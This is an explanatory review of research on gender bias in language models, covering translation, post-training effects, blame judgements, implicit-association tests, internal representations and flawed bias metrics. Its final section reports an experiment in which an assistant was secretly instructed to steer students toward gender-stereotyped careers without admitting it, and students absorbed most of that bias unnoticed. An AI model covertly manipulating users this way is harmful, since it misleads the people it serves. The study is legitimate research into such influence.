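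Some changes in wording do have consistent effects. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used "they" more and "he" less when a prompt mentioned gender or resembled a test. A fairness instruction also mentions gender, so a trial of such an instruction may partly measure this effect. A developer who tests only prompts that mention gender or resemble a test may also underestimate how often the model writes "he" in ordinary use.

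### Translations that show both forms

When a sentence leaves gender open, a translation program can show every correct version and let the user choose. For "the nurse", a Spanish translation would show both "la enfermera" and "el enfermero". *Gender, names and other mysteries* (2023) cites 2018 work on offering multiple translations, and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to ambiguous gender given how common it is. In *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024) trained standard translation models to produce all the grammatical alternatives without slowing the models down.

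Asking a general chat model for the alternatives worked less well in an early test. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how ChatGPT translated 50 English sentences into Italian when asked for every possible gender. Only 16 of the answers were complete and correct. Half lacked a valid alternative, and every missing alternative was feminine. For "pediatrician", ChatGPT gave only the masculine "dal pediatra". It also added wrong alternatives, such as "ginecologo" (gynaecologist) for "psychiatrist".

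Showing both gendered forms avoids having to decide how many nurses should be women. But it works only when the user can choose between them, and the viewer of a subtitled film cannot. Each additional person of unknown gender can also double the number of versions, so a sentence about three such people has up to eight translations.

### Fixed decisions and open-ended text

A constraint controls only the variable that its designer specifies. Jiang and colleagues trained models to write a code for a gender before each answer and to match the probability of each code to a target. When they asked a seven-billion-parameter model directly for the gender of American workers, its average distance from an even split fell from 31 percentage points to 6. When the model wrote stories about a day in a worker's life, the distance stayed at 38 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's own associations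 become harder to override in longer texts.

Gender bias can favour women in one output and men in another. In Hoffstedde and colleagues' experiment, women's names raised the scores, while in Keita and colleagues' main experiment, all five models estimated average salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the men's versions of the résumés. The two experiments used different models and résumés, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, an employer who equalised the scores could not assume that the salary estimates would be equal too.

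Someone also has to choose the target, and their assumption about the direction of a model's bias may be out of date. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to invent an American chief executive 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, while women make up 33.0% of actual chief executives and 49.8% of the population. A constraint that raised the number of women, on the old assumption that models write too few, would move these models further from both figures and from an even split.

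These objections are weaker when a model makes one fixed decision. An employer who uses a model only to choose whom to interview can name the variable, set a target, record every decision and compare women with equally qualified men. An auditor would need to measure mistaken rejections as well as interview rates, because the employer could close a gap in those rates by rejecting more good candidates from the favoured group, much as the census program missed more high-earning men.

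A chat assistant has no fixed list of decisions to audit. The same model may write a reference letter for one user and a bedtime story for the next, and a limit on interview rates doesn't affect what it writes in either case.

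## What post-training changes in chat models

A chat model that writes less gender-biased text than its base model may still have the associations it learned in pretraining. Suppose a base model writes stories in which nine out of ten nurses are women, and the assistant built from it writes stories in which only half are. The assistant may have lost the association between nurses and women, or it may have kept the association and learned not to express it in stories. The stories alone don't show which happened, but the difference matters because an unexpressed association could still affect the assistant's responses to other kinds of requests.

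Post-training can also make a model write about women more often without changing how it ranks occupations by gender. Suppose a base model writes 10% of mechanics and 90% of nurses as women, and the chat model built from it writes 25% of mechanics and 97% of nurses as women. Women are now more common in both jobs, but the chat model still writes most nurses as women and most mechanics as men.

### Four versions of one model

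Most studies test only the finished assistant, so they can't isolate the effect of post-training. Gadhia and colleagues used the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developers published a copy of the model from the end of each training stage. The four copies are the base model and three versions of the assistant, saved after training on example answers, then on preferences, and then with rewards.

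The researchers chose 15 occupations, from carpenter to secretary, and had each version write short narratives about a worker's background, daily life and ambitions. Each prompt specified the occupation and whether the worker had attended university. The prompts for half of the 19,200 narratives also stated the worker's gender, and the rest left it to the model.

A second language model then labelled the worker in each narrative as male, female or neither. Counting pronouns would have missed the workers in about 16% of the narratives with a stated gender, which were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns. The labels matched the stated gender 90.5% of the time and gave the opposite gender 5.5% of the time, so they are reliable enough for averages but not for individual narratives.

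When the prompt left gender open, each later version was more likely than the base model to make the worker a woman. Gadhia and colleagues express this in odds, the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man. The odds were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. To apply the last ratio to an occupation where the base model writes 50% women, start with odds of 1, multiply by 3.14, and convert back: 3.14 / 4.14 is 76%. The same ratios have different effects on other starting points:

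| Women in the base model's narratives | After imitating answers | After learning from preferences | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

Even after its odds triple, an occupation that starts at 1% female stays almost entirely male. The 95% confidence interval for the last ratio runs from 2.14 to 4.62 and overlaps heavily with the other two. The increase over the base model is clear, but the differences among the three later versions are less certain.

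These ratios can't show whether the ranking of occupations survived. They come from a logistic regression, which in outline is

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + stage + occupation + education + temperature

Here p is the probability that the worker is a woman, and temperature controls how random the model's word choice is. The formula adds the same amount to every occupation at a given stage, so the fitted ranking of occupations cannot change between stages, even if the real ranking did.

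The evidence has to come from the raw share of women in each occupation at each stage, which Gadhia and colleagues also plotted. The model remained least likely to write about women in male-dominated occupations. But in all except the most male-dominated occupations, it wrote about women more often than their share in American labour statistics, and the excess grew with each stage.

The regression is still useful for comparing the size of the effects. The odds of a woman, as a multiple of the odds for an artist, were 8.21 for a secretary, 7.40 for a nurse, 0.23 for an engineer, 0.016 for a mechanic and 0.006 for a carpenter. If half the artists were women, 89% of secretaries, 19% of engineers and 0.6% of carpenters would be women. Post-training roughly tripled the odds of a woman, while the odds for a secretary were more than a thousand times those for a carpenter.

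Part of the first increase may come from a difference in prompts. A base model only continues text, so its prompt was the opening of a narrative, while the later versions received an instruction to write one. This can't explain differences among the later versions, which all received the same instruction. Both kinds of prompt also invited the model to fill in missing details such as gender, and mentioning gender can change how a model writes.

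The base model already leaned towards women before post-training, writing more women than labour statistics would predict in nearly all of the 84 occupations studied. The example answers from the first stage don't explain the increase, because words for women outnumber words for men by only 7.7% and most of the 15 occupations appear mainly in connection with men.

Gadhia and colleagues also used the narratives with a stated gender to compare how the model writes about women and men. They estimated how varied the narratives were by turning each one into a vector and measuring how far apart the vectors were. In the base model, narratives about women were slightly more varied than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training increased the variety of narratives about men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was 0.27 after the first stage and too small to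 distinguish from zero after the other two.

Together, these estimates imply that after post-training, narratives about women were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less varied than those about men. Post-training also made the narratives less positive, but the drop was smaller for women. The finished assistant therefore wrote about women more often, but its narratives about them were more uniform and somewhat more positive than those about men. These differences in variety and tone made its portrayal of women and men less equal than before.

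### More women in the same order

Other models produce a high share of female characters, but their ranking of occupations by that share still follows gender stereotypes. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the opening of a story about a worker in each of 106 occupations. It collected 75 stories per occupation from each model and inferred the main character's gender from the name, a method that was correct for 98.8% of a hand-checked sample.

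Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only five. The median occupation in the study was 47.3% male in American labour statistics but less than 20% male in every model's stories. The models wrote mostly female characters even for some jobs that people consider neutral or slightly masculine, such as lawyer.

To compare rankings, Chen and colleagues used Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of occupations and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

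τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, τ was 0.72 with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems and 0.62 with labour statistics. If there were no ties, these values would mean that the model ordered 86% of job pairs the same way as the ratings and 81% the same way as the statistics. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the statistics.

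The difference is modest, and part of it may come from how the two lists categorise jobs. The ratings treat "writer" and "author" as separate jobs, but the labour statistics combine them, so some pairs of jobs that differ in the ratings are tied in the statistics. Either way, the ranking was far from random. A model that had lost its associations between gender and occupation would have shown no relation to either list.

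Chen and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the excess of women. They base this on GPT-2 XL, an older model without such post-training, which made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL also had different pretraining text from GPT-4o and far fewer parameters. The four versions of OLMo 3 are better evidence that post-training raises the share of women. They also show that a recent base model can lean towards women before post-training, which the comparison with GPT-2 XL could not reveal.

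### Animals without a gender

Post-trained models do not write mostly about women in every kind of story. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six models the opening "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving", and varied the animal and the place. They classified the 23,800 completions by the pronouns for the animal. A survey had given some 1,300 people almost the same task, always with the river:

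| Writer | Female | Male | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| Six models, river | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| Six models, all places | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.1, all places | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| OLMo 3, all places | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |

The models avoided giving characters a gender more often than people did, but this mostly reduced the number of female characters. In stories set at the river, they wrote female animals about a fifth as often as people did and male animals about four-fifths as often. Across all settings, when the models chose a gender, they chose male 95% of the time. The ranking of animals was also familiar, with cats making up more than half of the few female characters and bears being female in only eight stories out of 3,400.

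The survey is an imperfect baseline because its participants were readers of an online magazine who chose to take part. But the difference between models doesn't depend on it. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals male, compared with 40.2% for GPT-4o, so the newer model from the same company was not more balanced.

Finkley and colleagues speculate that developers use neutral language to counteract the models' known gender bias, but they did not test this by comparing the assistants with their base models. Walsh said of such models in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) that "we can only poke at them from the outside".

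OLMo 3 appears in both this study and the one by Gadhia and colleagues. An assistant from this family wrote more women into most occupations than labour statistics would predict, but made only 3.2% of its animals female. No single shift towards women or neutrality describes both results, so whatever post-training changed about the gender of workers did not carry over to animals.

### Harsher judgements of men

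Several studies from 2026 found that chat models judge men more severely than women for the same behaviour. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has done something wrong, such as secretly listening to a partner's recordings of bird-call practice, and asks for an opinion. Ten models answered two versions of each scenario, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

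In conflicts between couples, the models fully blamed male narrators more often than female ones, by an average of 23 percentage points. They also used 3.3 more punitive words per answer for men and devoted a larger share of each answer to empathy when the narrator was a woman. In conflicts with strangers or colleagues, the gap in full blame was only 6 points.

Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the answers, and it could have been biased. But GPT-5.4 gave very similar results, and human readers who had not seen the prompts agreed with 78% of a sample of Gemini's comparisons on blame.

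The gap in blame was smallest for minor violence, at 19 points, and largest for invasions of privacy, at 26. The main explanation for the harsher answers therefore can't be that a man's aggression is, on average, more physically dangerous to a partner.

The gap is harder to interpret because changing the narrator from a man to a woman in these scenarios also changed the partner from a girlfriend to a boyfriend. The models could have been reacting to the gender of the person who did wrong or of the person who was wronged.

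*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) changes the narrator's and the other person's gender independently, in 11,270 conflicts and four models, to separate their effects. Gender altered only a minority of verdicts, but the changes consistently favoured women. The other person's gender had 3 to 11 times as much effect as the narrator's. Much of the apparent harshness towards men may therefore come from a tendency to favour their girlfriends. This would also help explain why the gap was smaller in the public conflicts, where only the narrator's gender changed.

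In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), six of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, judged abuse of a man more acceptable than abuse of a woman. The average gap was nearly three times as large for abuse as for torture. Grammar also affects models' moral judgments. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) changed only the gender and pronouns in 550 sentences, and the best-performing model was most inclined to answer "unfair" when the sentence addressed several men as "you".

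To find out whether post-training creates the asymmetry, Si and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 4B, a small open model. These are the rates at which each version placed full blame on the narrator:

| Version | Couples: men | Couples: women | Public: men | Public: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.3% | 11.8% | 50.6% | 40.7% |
| Assistant | 48.9% | 23.3% | 65.3% | 52.4% |
| Reasoning assistant | 71.5% | 33.1% | 55.5% | 48.7% |

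The base model already blamed men more than women. In conflicts between couples, the gap grew from 7.5 points to 25.6 in the assistant and 38.4 in the version trained to reason before answering. In public conflicts, it rose slightly in the assistant and fell in the reasoning version. The gap may have grown because an assistant gives firmer verdicts in general, since its rate of full blame rose for women as well. A base model also tends to ramble when someone asks for advice, which leaves less of a verdict to measure.

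"Overcorrection" is too simple a name for these results. The word suggests that developers aimed for equality and pushed too far in favour of women. That might fit the stories about workers, but not the missing female animals. Leniency towards women can also be consistent with the old stereotype that women are gentler and need more protection.

### Tests for hidden associations

Some researchers have looked for associations that ordinary questions don't bring out. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues (2025), who also devised the test with Julia and Ben, adapted the Implicit Association Test for chat models. A prompt lists career words and family words in random order and asks the model to write a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" after each. The score is

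(share of career words given to Ben) + (share of family words given to Julia) − 1

A fully stereotyped answer scores 1, and a fully reversed one scores −1. If a model gives Ben three of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words, the score is 3/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.14. Bai and colleagues tested models for 21 stereotypes about gender, race, religion and health. They found bias in the expected direction for 15, although the same models showed little bias when asked directly.

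Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on those 15 stereotypes, three of which concern gender. They compared models answering at once with models that first write out their reasoning:

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
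| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, but the Claude row compares Opus 4.1 with reasoning on and off. Because its parameters were the same in both conditions, the association was still in the model when it gave the fairer answers. Reasoning changed only whether the association determined the answers. The stereotype that links men with careers and women with families was among those that reasoning weakened most.

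Apsel and Jones also tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. People rate "cause" as a neutral word, but it usually appears near bad things such as damage, while "restore" appears near good ones. Reasoning did not reduce the models' tendency to pair "restore" with pleasant words and "cause" with unpleasant ones. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning lets models apply values they learned in post-training, which cover stereotypes about women but not the connotations of "cause".

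It is less clear what a high score means for the model's users. The prompt requires a name for every word, and the stereotype is the only sensible basis for choosing one. A person who knew the stereotype and rejected it might still use it to complete the exercise. Apsel and Jones note that psychologists have long disagreed about what the human version of the test measures, and that a lower score could mean less bias or just better performance on this task.

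Lee and Lai (2026) measured effort in five models, rather than their answers, by counting reasoning tokens, the word fragments a model writes while working towards an answer. Using more tokens for a pairing that contradicts a stereotype would be like a person reacting to it more slowly. One model showed the reverse pattern. Token counts are also ambiguous, because a model may write more when a pairing is difficult or when it discusses whether the task is offensive.

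### Looking inside the model

Fuentes and Mueller searched for hidden bias in the internal representations of three small assistants, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They averaged the representations of sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", did the same for sentences from beginners, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction for expertise. Projecting a prompt's representation onto this direction gives a score for how strongly the model represents the user as an expert.

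The researchers then asked 2,000 work questions from 20 professions and added a line about the user, such as "I'm a woman". They recorded the expertise score and the answer's reading level, which combines sentence length and word difficulty. Users who named a relevant profession generally scored higher than users who named an unrelated one, and adults scored higher than children, so the score tracks something like expertise.

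The abstract lists gender among the attributes that influence the models' estimates of expertise even when their answers don't differ. The main text also describes the effects of gender and race as hidden. But the caption to the main results reports no significant differences by gender or race.

The paper's hiring test gives the same result. The researchers put names suggesting different genders and races on 111 résumés. Gemma 2 9B accepted 76.6% of the résumés with white women's names and 80.2% of those with white men's names, a gap well within the margin of error. The average expertise scores were 67.22 for white women and 67.28 for white men. Among Black candidates, women scored slightly higher than men (67.16 to 67.01). In an appendix, the researchers report that neither the hiring rates nor the expertise scores differed significantly.

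The averages could hide differences in opposite directions. Fuentes and Mueller report that gender affected the expertise score in some professions, and that Gemma 2 9B gave higher scores to Black and Hispanic women and lower ones to white men. However, 20 professions and three models allow 60 comparisons between women and men, and about three of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The evidence for a hidden gender bias in these models is therefore weak.

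The evidence is better for income. Users who described themselves as low-income got simpler answers than high-income users, so this bias was visible in the models' behaviour. A comparison with the assistants' base models showed that post-training had introduced this gap. Post-training left the relative order of the groups' expertise scores mostly unchanged.

Fuentes and Mueller also tested whether the models use the expertise direction. Adding the direction to Gemma 2 2B's representations raised the share of candidates it accepted from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8%. Large changes along this direction can therefore affect decisions, but this doesn't show that the tiny differences between women and men do. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so that model's decisions evidently depended on other things.

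### An association that never affects an answer

Suppose a better experiment found a model that internally rates women as less expert than men but treats both the same. Under Fuentes and Mueller's definition, which covers internal estimates, the model would be biased. Their main reason for examining a model's internals is that no set of tests covers every request. Instructions not to discriminate worked in Karvonen and Marks's simple hiring prompts but failed in their realistic ones. Fuentes and Mueller add that hostile prompts and further training can bring back behaviour that post-training had suppressed. In a milder example, turning off Claude Opus 4.1's reasoning was enough to bring back stereotyped answers.

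Not every hidden association should count as a bias, because a competent model needs many of them, for instance to explain why the riddle about the surgeon puzzles people. If having these associations were a bias, every model that understood the riddle would be biased, and the word would no longer distinguish a model that discriminates from one that explains discrimination.

This objection is stronger for general knowledge than for a judgement about a particular person. A link between "nurse" and "woman" is information about how people talk and who does the job. But a model that lowers its estimate of a user's expertise because she is a woman has already made a mistake about her. If that mistake never changed an answer, a decision or the tone of a reply, she would still lose nothing by it, and nobody else would read anything demeaning. An association with no such effect is better described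 as a "risk" than a "bias".

Researchers can't establish that a hidden association never affects a model's answers, only that it made no difference in the cases they tried. They could learn more by shifting the model's representation of a woman by the difference between it and that of an equally qualified man, then checking whether the answer changes. An employer that screens applicants with one fixed prompt could run this check on a large sample of real résumés and reasonably stop worrying if nothing changed. The developer of a general assistant can't sample every future conversation, and so has more reason to treat a hidden association as a problem before it affects an answer.

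## Whether lower bias scores mean fairer behaviour

A language model's bias score can improve without the model doing less harm. Papers that propose a debiasing method usually report a lower bias score, and readers infer that the model is now less harmful. This inference assumes that the score fell because the model became less biased, and that the score tracks harm. But the score can also improve because the model has become worse at language, and an association inside a model may have little to do with how it treats a job applicant.

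The premise that lower bias scores mean fairer behaviour is most doubtful for intrinsic measures. These measures, such as the WEAT, use a model's representations or word probabilities. Extrinsic measures assess a system's behaviour in a task, such as ranking résumés. They take more work because someone has to build the system and collect realistic cases.

### How a worse model can score better

StereoSet, one of the intrinsic tests that Thakur and colleagues used, gives a model a context and three continuations. In one item, the context is "Our housekeeper is" and the options are "Mexican" (the stereotype), "American" and "computer". The stereotype score is how often the model ranks the stereotyped option above the other sensible one, and the language score is how often it ranks a sensible option above the meaningless one.

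As Meade and colleagues point out, a model that chose at random would get the ideal stereotype score of 50%. Suppose a model has a score of s, and a debiasing method damages it so that it chooses at random on a fraction q of the items. Its new score is

(1 − q) × s + q × 50%

If s is 60% and q is a half, the score improves to 55%, although the model has learned nothing about fairness.

Meade and colleagues compared debiasing methods on four models from 2018 and 2019. The table shows some of their results for gender. SentenceDebias subtracts a gender direction from the representations of whole sentences. BERT's perplexity is an approximation and isn't comparable with GPT-2's.

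| Model and method | Stereotype score | Language score | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.3% | 84.2% | 4.5 |
| BERT, gender-swapped text | 59.6% | 83.1% | 4.1 |
| BERT, INLP | 57.3% | 80.6% | 6.2 |
| GPT-2 | 62.7% | 91.0% | 30.2 |
| GPT-2, gender-swapped text | 64.0% | 90.4% | 35.3 |
| GPT-2, INLP | 60.2% | 91.6% | 42.5 |
| GPT-2, SentenceDebias | 56.1% | 87.4% | 65.5 |

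The largest improvement in the stereotype score came with a doubling of GPT-2's perplexity. Most of the debiased models became worse at predicting text. BERT debiased with gender-swapped text was an exception, possibly because that method involved extra training on Wikipedia, and the perplexity test also uses Wikipedia text.

Random choices alone probably don't explain the SentenceDebias result. To lower its stereotype score from 62.7% to 56.1% that way, GPT-2 would have to choose at random on about half the items. Its language score would then fall to about 70%, but it fell only to 87.4%. However, telling a sensible sentence from a meaningless one is easier than choosing between two sensible ones. A damaged model could lose its preference between sensible sentences first, so the two scores aren't enough to determine how much of the improvement is real.

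Some researchers combine them into a single number, ICAT:

ICAT = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Here L is the language score and S the stereotype score, both in percent, and ICAT combines them. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) gives a random guesser's ICAT as 50. But it counts an item towards L if either sensible option beats the meaningless one, which would happen by chance two-thirds of the time, so a random guesser would get about 67. A fluent model with L = 91 and S = 65 would get 63.7, so even a combined score can rank a random guesser above a fluent model.

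Debiasing has similar side effects in newer models. Chand and colleagues applied four methods to ten models with one to seven billion parameters. Two methods subtracted a bias direction from the model's activations, one edited its parameters, and one added instructions to the prompt. Reducing one kind of bias, such as gender, often increased another, such as religion, or made the model less coherent. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that BiasEdit, the parameter-editing method, significantly lowered the language scores of every model tested.

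The loss may be avoidable. In *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed only GPT-2's stored vectors for occupations and left the later layers alone. This raised the largest version's perplexity only from 14.8 to 15.0, whereas INLP raised it to 17.7. But the medium version's perplexity doubled from 18.5 to 36.9. Liu and colleagues also report a perplexity of about 67 quadrillion for the smallest GPT-2 after INLP, while Meade and colleagues found 42.5, so how much a method appears to harm a model can evidently depend heavily on how researchers implement it.

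### Damage that an average hides

A debiased model may still do well on practical tasks after further training. Meade and colleagues trained their debiased models on GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. BERT's average score was 77.7 without debiasing and between 76.3 and 77.8 with it. Meade and colleagues suggest that training on a task lets a model relearn whatever the debiasing removed. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) reported that BERT's GLUE average was 0.82 both before and after debiasing.

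These averages include many sentences that gender debiasing would hardly affect. In *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) therefore scored items containing gendered words or occupations separately. Of the 1,043 sentences in the grammar task, only 174 contained a word for women. After BERT was trained on gender-swapped text, its score on this task fell by 1.36 points overall but by 3.42 points on those 174 sentences.

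Kaneko and colleagues tested three debiasing methods on nine tasks. In all 27 combinations, debiasing had a worse effect on items with words for women than on the task as a whole. A single difference based on 174 sentences could be noise, but a pattern this consistent is less likely to be. Most of the differences were small, and the study covered only BERT. A developer who checks only the average could still miss damage to the sentences that debiasing is most likely to affect.

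### Tests that disagree

A method can also improve a model's score on one bias test and worsen it on another. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) trained GPT-2 further on gender-swapped text. The model's score on CrowS-Pairs improved from 56.9% to 55.0%. They also used SEAT, which applies the WEAT to simple sentences such as "This is Amy". On the SEAT test that compares mathematics with the arts, the effect size rose from −0.02, or almost no bias, to 0.86.

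Jeoung and Diesner also used causal mediation analysis, which changes an input and traces the effect through parts of the model. The full effect on the output uses the ratio

R = probability of "she" / probability of "he"

They compared the ratio R after "The engineer said that" with R after "The woman said that". Averaged over many occupations, this kind of change in subject raised R by 287% in ordinary GPT-2 and by 205% after training on swapped text. This looks like a reduction in bias, because the gap between "engineer" and "woman" has narrowed.

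But the gap can narrow either because the model has become less likely to write "he" for an engineer or because it has become less likely to write "she" for a woman. When Jeoung and Diesner trained GPT-2 to detect offensive comments, without any debiasing, the increase fell until "woman" made "she" only 12% more likely than "engineer" did. The model may therefore have lost the definition of "woman" rather than a stereotype about engineers.

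Some of the disagreement comes from the test items. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two tests of pronoun resolution, WinoBias and Winogender. It found that the tests often rely on unstated assumptions about stereotypes and don't make clear what they measure.

In one StereoSet item, the stereotyped continuation of "My neighbor is Hispanic" is "He doesn't speak English" and the alternative is "He went to college and is a teacher." These aren't opposites, since a teacher may not speak English. They also differ in length and subject, and either difference could affect the probabilities a model assigns them.

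CrowS-Pairs usually changes fewer words, but this doesn't solve the problem. One of its sentence pairs describes a man in one version and a woman in the other as highly skilled in engineering design. A model that assigned higher probability to "man" and "he" in every context would prefer the stereotyped version, regardless of what it had learned about engineers. This could plausibly happen, because words for men were twice as common as words for women in the text that Trhlik and colleagues used.

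*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that crowd workers judged 80% of sampled items from its own test valid, compared with 62% of those from StereoSet. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) still found considerable noise in both tests and cleaned them before use.

The tests are also small. The version of StereoSet that Chand and colleagues used had 242 gender items. A model with no preference would score between about 44% and 56% on 95% of test sets of this size. Comparing two versions of a model on the same items is more precise, but a fall of one point is only two or three items. Meade and colleagues conclude that such tests can identify a biased model but can't show that a model is unbiased.

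### From intrinsic scores to behaviour

Even a perfect intrinsic measure would help an employer only if it predicted how a system behaves. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this on hundreds of trained models. They started with word vectors from word2vec and fastText, a method that also uses fragments of words. They then reduced or increased the bias, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving the finished word vectors closer together or further apart.

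They used each set of vectors to train a system either to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. For gender, they measured bias in the vectors with the WEAT. They measured bias in the task by the gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds).

Systems whose vectors were more biased on the WEAT did not consistently have larger gaps. The clearest link was in pronoun resolution with word2vec, where WEAT scores and gaps had a moderate positive correlation. With fastText, the same task showed no significant correlation. In English hate speech detection, the correlation for recall was positive when the researchers had edited the vectors and negative when they had changed the training text. In Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation under any condition.

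The choice of embedding algorithm could reverse the bias in a task. Before any debiasing, the English hate-speech system with fastText was 10 points more precise on hate speech against men than on hate speech against women, but with word2vec it was 4 points less precise on hate speech against men.

Later studies suggest that the mismatch arises partly because the two measures cover different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using words taken from the tasks themselves. The WEAT then had a moderate to high correlation with bias in pronoun resolution, but still little or none with bias in hate-speech detection. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation between an intrinsic measure and task bias disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the researchers calculated the intrinsic measure on a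 different dataset.

An intrinsic score may therefore help when it covers the words a task depends on. But a developer who knows the task well enough to choose those words can usually test the task directly.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied fixed word vectors and classification, not chat models. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) tested four more recent models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. For each of 28 occupations, they put each of 470 first names into 270 biographies and asked each model to identify the person's job.

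For each occupation, the extrinsic measure was the correlation between how common a name is among women and how often the model predicted the job correctly. A positive value means the model did better on biographies with women's names. The intrinsic measure was the correlation between the component of the name's representation along a gender direction and the probability the model gave to the correct job.

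Across the 28 occupations, the two measures had a correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. This is much better than chance, but the intrinsic measure was unreliable for individual jobs:

| Occupation, in Llama 3.1 8B | Extrinsic measure | Intrinsic measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pastor | −0.55 | −0.65 |
| Nurse | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Accountant | −0.10 | −0.42 |

Someone who looked only inside the model would miss most of the bias for nurses and expect a substantial bias for accountants, where there was very little. These correlations measure how consistently accuracy changes with a name's gender, not the size of the change, so even a small difference in accuracy could produce a high correlation.

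Correlation across models or occupations also doesn't show whether reducing an intrinsic bias would change behaviour. The strongest evidence that it can comes from *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* by Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025). They trained three chat models to give "women" and "men" equal probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. They then trained the models to predict people's income, employment or credit risk.

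In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the two answers fell from 0.560 to 0.059, a reduction of almost 90%. For each model and task, the researchers then compared women and men on overall accuracy, the share of positive predictions, and error rates. Of the resulting 27 gaps, 23 shrank, and predictive accuracy did not change significantly.

The improvements were often much smaller than the fall in the intrinsic score. In Llama's income predictions, the gap between men and women in positive predictions fell only from 0.308 to 0.303. In its credit predictions, that gap grew from 0.050 to 0.118, and the gap in error rates grew from 0.130 to 0.240. The credit dataset is small, so those results may be unstable. Arzaghi and colleagues rely on a significance test that counts how often a gap shrank, not by how much.

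The link may be stronger when users prompt a model without training it further. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) notes that earlier work had found no significant transfer of bias from pretrained models to fine-tuned ones. Using the same kind of measure for both stages, it found that bias can transfer under prompting. This is plausible because fine-tuning can change the associations that affect a task, whereas prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

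### From an assistant to a student's essay

A model's biased answer can affect someone else if a user adopts it. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Contaminated Collaboration* by having 123 undergraduates each write a career plan for a fictional graduate. The researchers wrote four biographies, each in a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. They randomly assigned each student a biography and one of three conditions: no AI, a neutral assistant or a biased one.

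Both assistants were Llama 3.3 70B with different hidden instructions. One was told to base its suggestions on the graduate's experience and skills, and the other was told to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs without admitting it. Students with an assistant had to send it at least three prompts, but they wrote the final plan themselves.

A classifier then measured agency, the share of sentences that described the graduate as independent or ambitious rather than warm or cooperative. The researchers also counted how often students recommended a job in which more than 60% of American workers shared the graduate's gender:

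| Condition | Agency, men | Agency, women | Gap | Stereotypical job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71% |

When the biased assistant wrote plans by itself, the gap was 0.343, so about 70% of it appeared in the students' own essays. Nearly all the change was in essays about women, which described them as less independent and less ambitious. No student reported noticing anything unusual about the assistant's suggestions.

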